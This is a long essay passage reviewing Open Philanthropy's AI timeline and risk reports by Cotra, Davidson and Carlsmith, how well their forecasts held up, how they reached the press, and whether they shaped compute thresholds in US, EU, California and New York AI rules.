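A simplified calculation shows how much these rates matter. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Suppose that transformative AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, close to Cotra's median. The gap is about 11.5 orders of magnitude, and

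years to close the gap = 11.5 ÷ log₁₀(annual growth)

| Growth rates used | Effective compute per year | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected compute and algorithms | 3.6× | 21 | 2041 |
| Measured compute, expected algorithms | 4.7× | 17 | 2037 |
| Expected compute, measured algorithms | 8.3× | 12.5 | 2032–33 |
| Measured compute and algorithms | 10.7× | 11 | 2031 |

Correcting only the figure for algorithms removes about eight of the ten years. Even the uncorrected date is earlier than Cotra's 2050, because growth in the example continues at its early pace, while she expected spending to slow and algorithms to run out of room for improvement.

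When Crox put Epoch's rates into Davidson's full model, the model predicted AGI in 2030. Alexander remarks that this matches current opinion. But many current forecasters rely on the same Epoch measurements, so their agreement with the model is weak evidence that the date is right.

Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Alexander attributes the error to differences between tasks, which can change the measured speed of progress tenfold. By 2020, researchers had already found most of the simple improvements on the old image-recognition test Cotra started from, while the most advanced AI systems still had plenty of room to improve. Cotra also limited the total algorithmic improvement for each anchor, allowing a thousandfold improvement by 2100 for the medium-horizon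 anchor. If algorithms improved threefold each year, they would reach that limit in a little over six years.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had criticised her for entering such rates as single numbers, which left her uncertainty about them out of her final distribution. It argued that the distribution should be much wider. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the same criticism and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster, though he had two more years of data. The table supports this criticism, because plausible changes to the growth rates move the date by a decade. A model that treated the rates as uncertain would therefore have put more than 8% on 2030.

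The former Berkeley researcher instead thought Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she left out the help that AI would give to AI research. Davidson's model includes that help, but its median was only a decade earlier than hers. Alexander also thought that AI's help had barely begun to have an effect by early 2026. The error about algorithms accounts for more of the gap up to that point.

### Whether the anchors hold up

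Crox's rerun does not show that the anchors were right, because it keeps the training requirement that Davidson derived from them. Alexander argues that the anchors hardly matter, because the highest and lowest cancel out and the gap of about twelve orders of magnitude makes the differences between the rest look small. He is only partly right. Each order of magnitude in the training requirement takes nearly two years of growth to cover at the expected rate and about one year at the measured rate, and Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are several orders of magnitude apart. Even if the extremes cancel out, the middle estimates could still be wrong.

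The former Berkeley researcher defended the anchors on other grounds. People had compared natural and man-made versions of a few things for which the answer is known, and the man-made versions tended to differ from the natural ones by similar amounts. The written support for this was an eight-page document, which the researcher considered fragile. A better test would include many more artefacts and check whether the pattern also held for the technology of 1950 or 2000. Even so, the researcher thought compute-based forecasts were better than the alternatives people had tried.

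By February 2026, Alexander had seen no sign of the new paradigm that he took Yudkowsky to be predicting. The nearest candidate was test-time compute, in which a model improves its answers by doing more computation when someone uses it, but Alexander thought this change was too small to count. His critics point out that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations typically brought a hundredfold increase. They credit test-time compute with much of the recent acceleration and think a forecast based on training compute would miss this kind of change. Others answer that users have to pay for the extra computation every time, so it may have brought progress forward by a couple of years without altering the longer trend.

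That argument bears more on the method than on the date. Yudkowsky expected AI before the 2050s whether deep learning succeeded early or something replaced it. So far, progress in deep learning has been enough to make the earlier date look likely.

The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett is among those who still defend Cotra's date. He points out that she defined transformative AI as software that would speed up economic growth tenfold if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Annual world growth would have to rise from 2–3% to 20–30%, enough to more than double the economy within four years. Barnett thinks a median of about 2050 is still reasonable for this, and his own is about 2045. His argument supports the date but not the growth rates she used to reach it. It also shows that Yudkowsky was using a different standard when he described 2050 as Cotra's median for AGI.

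Yudkowsky gave few dates of his own. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander mentions a not entirely serious bet on 2030 that he made at even odds with the economist Bryan Caplan. Another commenter took 2028 to 2030 as Yudkowsky's implied median and calculated that he would prove closer than Cotra if AI capable of replacing humanity arrived before 2037, which the commenter thought 55% likely. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison because he had told Cotra that neither of them knew the timing. He had said her timelines were too long only to indicate the likely direction of her error.

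### Whether other forecasters followed

Some of the best-known later forecasters expected far less progress than Cotra did, though they should have stayed fairly close to her report if it had limited how much progress people dared to predict. Cotra had projected a billion-dollar training run by 2025. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050, according to a commenter who compared the two forecasts. Their figure for 2050 was less than a third of Cotra's for 2025, and Crox's audit found that she was roughly right about spending.

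Forecasters in the same tournament predicted when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in 2025. Yudkowsky remembered the superforecasters giving this a 1% chance by that year. The commenter who had compared the spending forecasts checked the tournament's report and found that the superforecasters' 5th-percentile date was 2025, so they had given it at least a 5% chance. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose views the same commenter used as a stand-in for Open Philanthropy's, had given it 8%, and Yudkowsky had given it 16%.

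Yudkowsky suspected that the superforecasters or their organisers had sensed what kind of disagreement Open Philanthropy would welcome. The commenter thought a simpler explanation was that most of the world, including superforecasters, underestimated AI. The commenter argued that the superforecasters' numbers should have been higher if they had wanted to please Open Philanthropy, or if it had picked people who agreed with it. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point and moved somewhat towards thinking that superforecasters were simply worse at forecasting AI than Open Philanthropy.

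Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist, had a similar experience with forecasts he commissioned from the company Hypermind with Open Philanthropy's funding. Progress on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, surprised almost everyone, including AI specialists he had consulted as a check. The better forecasters adjusted after the first surprise and were mostly well calibrated from then on. Benchmark results seem to have influenced their forecasts more than any report did.

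It is harder to tell whether the reports affected forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. As one commenter noted, many of its users work in AI or belong to the communities that discussed these reports, so they are more likely than most forecasters to have read them. But OpenAI released GPT-3 a few months before Cotra posted her report, and ChatGPT two months before Davidson's came out. A shift in Metaculus's AGI dates around either publication could easily be a response to the new model. To attribute the shift to the report, one would need users who said the report had changed their forecasts.

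### What happened to the 5% estimate

Open Philanthropy invited challenges to its views on timelines and risk in its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest. Yudkowsky complained that all the prize money went to people arguing for longer timelines or lower risk, which he said he could have predicted. The commenter who had defended the superforecasters was not convinced that this revealed what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear, because Open Philanthropy had taken on the contest only after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency company whose charitable arm had started it, and did not seem excited about the entries. A timid funder could also have the opposite motive, and reward alarming forecasts to make its own look moderate. Even if Yudkowsky is right, the prizes are evidence of what the judges favoured, not that Carlsmith's 5% had influenced the entrants.

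There is little sign that people at Open Philanthropy treated the figure as an upper limit. The former Berkeley researcher recalled that Nate Soares of MIRI was one of the report's expert reviewers, so Open Philanthropy had sought criticism from Yudkowsky's institute. Shlegeris thought at the time that the report's low estimate was "silly" and believed that most people making AI-risk grants at Open Philanthropy had higher estimates. Carlsmith soon raised his own estimate above 10%. In August 2022, before ChatGPT, Karnofsky published a range for the chance of an AI takeover. In 2025 he said he would now lower the top of that range, perhaps to around 50%, so the original range went well above any estimate in Carlsmith's report.

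Low estimates were also circulating before Carlsmith's 2021 report. Ord had put the existential risk from AI at 10% in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, so a later forecaster who gave a figure of 5% or 10% did not necessarily take it from Carlsmith.

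## How the reports reached the press and whether they shaped compute rules

Cotra's report is 169 pages long, and Davidson's model has 16 main parameters and 50 minor ones. General readers were more likely to learn about them from summaries by Karnofsky and Alexander.

In *The Most Important Century* (2021), a series of 11 posts on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that AI could automate scientific research this century and set off explosive growth, after which people might no longer be the main force in world events. He described many of the posts as summaries of longer analyses by others. One explains bio anchors, the framework he called the main factor in his own forecasts. Cotra wrote a guest post on why modern AI might end up with the wrong goals. In a footnote, Karnofsky recommended Carlsmith's report for its detailed premises and a Vox article for a short introduction. He also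 warned that there was no expert consensus for or against his claims, because no field of experts studied these questions.

When Alexander wrote *Biological Anchors* in February 2022, he described a "small cottage industry" of summaries of Cotra's report and drew on two of them. He also tried giving more weight to her lifetime anchor, cutting the spending limit to a tenth of hers, slowing the fall in chip prices and speeding up the improvement in algorithms. Together these changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065. Metaculus's median was also 2052, though Alexander noted that its forecasters could have read Cotra. An expert survey from before her report had given 2062, so her influence cannot explain all of the agreement on mid-century dates.

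Alexander discussed Davidson's model in 2023 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He quoted a short calculation to show how AI could accelerate its own development. If 20,000 researchers take two years to double the quality of AI software, one doubling requires 40,000 researcher-years. The calculation assumes that by the time AGI arrives, a doubling requires 100 times as much work, or four million researcher-years, because the easier ideas have already been found. A company with enough chips to train an AGI could then run about 100 million copies of it on a tenth of those chips. The copies would finish that doubling in about two weeks, which the original calculation rounds up to a month.

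Some details of the reports changed in later accounts. Alexander put the evolution anchor at 10⁴¹ FLOP in 2022, as Cotra had, but at 10⁴⁵ FLOP when he wrote about her report again on Astral Codex Ten in 2026.

### Who the newspapers quoted

Karnofsky was still publishing his series when The New York Times ran *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* (October 2021). He told Klein that AI capable of greatly accelerating science looked more likely than not this century. He said a team at Open Philanthropy had spent years looking for weak points in this argument, and named its *Report on Explosive Growth*, an earlier study by Davidson. Klein mostly questioned what such growth would be good for. He pointed out that drug trials would still take years, and that people had not shared the wealth they already had.

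Cotra's numbers appeared in the same newspaper ten months later. In *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting* (August 2022), the columnist Kevin Roose interviewed her, reported her new, shorter timelines and treated her as an authority on the subject. Cotra later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that she had spoken about the future of AI at DealBook, the newspaper's business conference.

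Later articles could explain the same ideas without her. Will Henshall's *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* (TIME, 2024) named none of the three reports. It went directly from Hans Moravec's comparison of computers and brains in the 1990s to a model by Epoch AI. Epoch's model estimates how much training compute an AI would need to reproduce human writing almost flawlessly, and assumes such an AI could do the writer's work. It gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2033. Henshall compared this with a survey of AI researchers, whose combined answers gave 2047, and a median of about 2070 from superforecasters.

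The article also gives the survey's median probability, 5%, that advanced AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. This estimate is unrelated to Carlsmith's work, and anyone who quoted a 5% risk after 2023 could have been quoting the survey.

The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) explained effective compute using only Aschenbrenner's essays and Epoch's measurements. It does not mention Cotra or Davidson, who both used the concept before Aschenbrenner did. Its readers learned to think of AI progress in orders of magnitude from Aschenbrenner, whose documented source was Epoch. A few articles cannot establish how the press as a whole changed, but they show that by 2024 a journalist could write about compute-based forecasts without reading Open Philanthropy's.

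The best-documented political reader, US Vice President JD Vance, also came to the subject through a later work. In May 2025 Kokotajlo discussed AI 2027 with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, and soon afterwards Vance told Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's "paper". When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, given the race with China, Vance said that he didn't know. His answer did not commit him to any policy, and nothing in the exchange suggests that he knew the models Kokotajlo and his co-authors had worked with.

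### How a compute threshold works

Lawmakers also adopted training compute as a measure. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra legal duties. The developer can work out how much compute a run will use before training starts, by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's useful speed and the length of the run. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a project with 25,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in just under four months, and 10²⁵ in less than twelve days.

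| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Tell the government about training, security and safety tests | Signed October 2023, rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft, report incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Report critical incidents; the largest developers must also publish a safety framework | Took effect January 2026 |
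| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's, after amendments | Signed December 2025, with effect from January 2027 |

The thresholds have somewhat different legal effects. The EU presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", but the developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The US order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a much smaller model might be dangerous in that field. None of these rules requires a licence to train a model.

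### Whether the reports lie behind the thresholds

The legal texts do not cite Cotra, Carlsmith or Davidson. This is only weak evidence that the reports did not shape the rules, because laws seldom cite research, but the size of the thresholds also suggests they came from elsewhere. Cotra's median requirement for transformative AI was about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a billion times the American threshold. Better algorithms had narrowed the gap by 2023, but by far less than a factor of a billion. Only her lifetime anchor, which she weighted at 5%, was near the American threshold. The thresholds were close to the compute used to train the largest models of the time. Google's PaLM, from 2022, had used a quarter of the EU's amount.

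The laws also count raw operations, whereas Cotra and Davidson adjusted their compute figures for the quality of the algorithms, which was essential to their forecasts. A lawmaker who had borrowed the structure of either model would probably have set a threshold that fell as algorithms improved. The EU came closest by allowing the Commission to change the threshold in response to better algorithms or hardware.

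*Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, is a more likely source for the American figure. In July 2023, three months before the executive order, it gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a possible threshold. The paper argued that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. That argument does not depend on any date for transformative AI.

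The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs with the backing of some 30 governments, covers Carlsmith's subject under the name "loss of control". It describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely this is and does not adopt a figure such as his 5%. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025, after the US and the EU had already chosen their thresholds, so his argument could not have influenced either choice through it.

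Open Philanthropy's grants are a more plausible route to influence than citations of its reports. Politico traced much of this money in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before the centre's launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. It gave the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation, $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risk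 and $10 million in May for biosecurity.

That April, RAND's Jeff Alstott circulated a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. Both he and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in the Biden White House. In a follow-up that December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft Biden's executive order, including its reporting requirements for the most powerful AI systems. This is the closest documented link between Open Philanthropy's grantees and a compute threshold.

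The organisations denied that the money had bought their conclusions. RAND told Politico that its rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis, and CSET said it had complete independence in its research. Horizon said it did not pursue particular policies or select fellows for their views on long-term risk. But a recruitment document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also valuing ideological diversity. Critics such as Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, mainly feared that the focus on existential danger would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy.

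The three reports may have had no effect on the grants, even if the grants affected the rules. CSET received its first $55 million before Cotra had written most of her report. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen, two of Open Philanthropy's leaders, link its early work to its 2016 forecast, which predates all three reports. They also quote Luke Muehlhauser, who runs its AI governance programme, as unsure in 2020 whether tighter regulation would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them, a question that a forecast of when AI would arrive could not settle. The RAND and Horizon grants came after Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports, which could have made Open Philanthropy more willing to spend, but the published record does not show that they did.

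In Muehlhauser's account, public writing played a small direct role in policy progress. He argued that most concrete progress came from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples were the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft EU code of practice for general-purpose models, companies' safety policies and controls on chip exports. He also said that AI-risk writings had influenced many of these people years earlier. The reports may have been among those writings, but he did not say which ones he meant. His description is compatible with Politico's, although he considered the work useful and the critics in Politico's coverage objected to it as hidden influence.

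Open Philanthropy continued making grants after the first compute thresholds. Berger and Oehlsen include California's SB 53 in a list of work they find valuable, only some of which their organisation had funded. They also value frameworks for forecasting timelines and takeoff. Open Philanthropy has funded Epoch AI, whose estimates help outsiders judge which models have crossed a threshold, so it helped pay for measuring training compute as well as for policy research. Open Philanthropy could have had this influence without Cotra's anchors.

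### An older reason to count operations

AI researchers were already using training compute to track progress before any of the reports. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI's Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In January 2020, eight months before Cotra posted her draft, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws for language models. Henshall reports that Sam Altman told TIME this discovery had made him realise in 2019 that AGI might come much sooner than most people thought. A policymaker could have concluded from OpenAI's work alone that the largest training runs deserved special attention.

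Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so the two were not entirely separate. But OpenAI's research shows that the case for watching training compute did not depend on the three reports.

Compute is also a practical measure for regulators who want to know about a powerful model before its release, because developers can calculate it in advance. Berger and Oehlsen note that AI companies can't fully predict what a model will be able to do until they have developed it. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares nearly all small companies and universities. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, made a similar argument in response to the charge that such rules would protect OpenAI and Anthropic. He said rules for the largest models would burden those companies and spare start-ups. Raji expected licensing to do the opposite, because only a few companies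 could afford to comply. Her objection applies less to the rules in the table, which mostly require testing and disclosure.

This explanation accounts for the choice of unit better than the reports do. It explains less about why governments wanted to regulate catastrophic risks at all. The funding network, and possibly Carlsmith's and Cotra's arguments, could have mattered more there. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Alstott had talked about existential risk, especially from biological weapons, which a senator could find alarming without a date or a FLOP count.

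### Whether training compute still indicates danger

The main criticism of compute thresholds is that the link between training compute and ability keeps changing. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, as Epoch's measurements suggest, a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023 takes less than 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. Meanwhile the largest training runs keep growing, so models well behind the best also cross a fixed threshold. The threshold can therefore cover models that are no longer remarkable while missing others that need less compute but have the abilities that first worried lawmakers.

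Training thresholds also leave out test-time compute, the computation that a model does in use. The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued more generally in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 that September, he said the earlier bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

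Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler proposed using it as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely. Tests of what a model can do would then determine any stricter measures. A threshold that catches some harmless models would mean only a little paperwork and testing for their developers. A dangerous model below the threshold is harder to deal with. The EU can designate smaller models, but that helps only if someone notices them. California's law requires the state to review its definitions every year, but legislators must still act to change the threshold.
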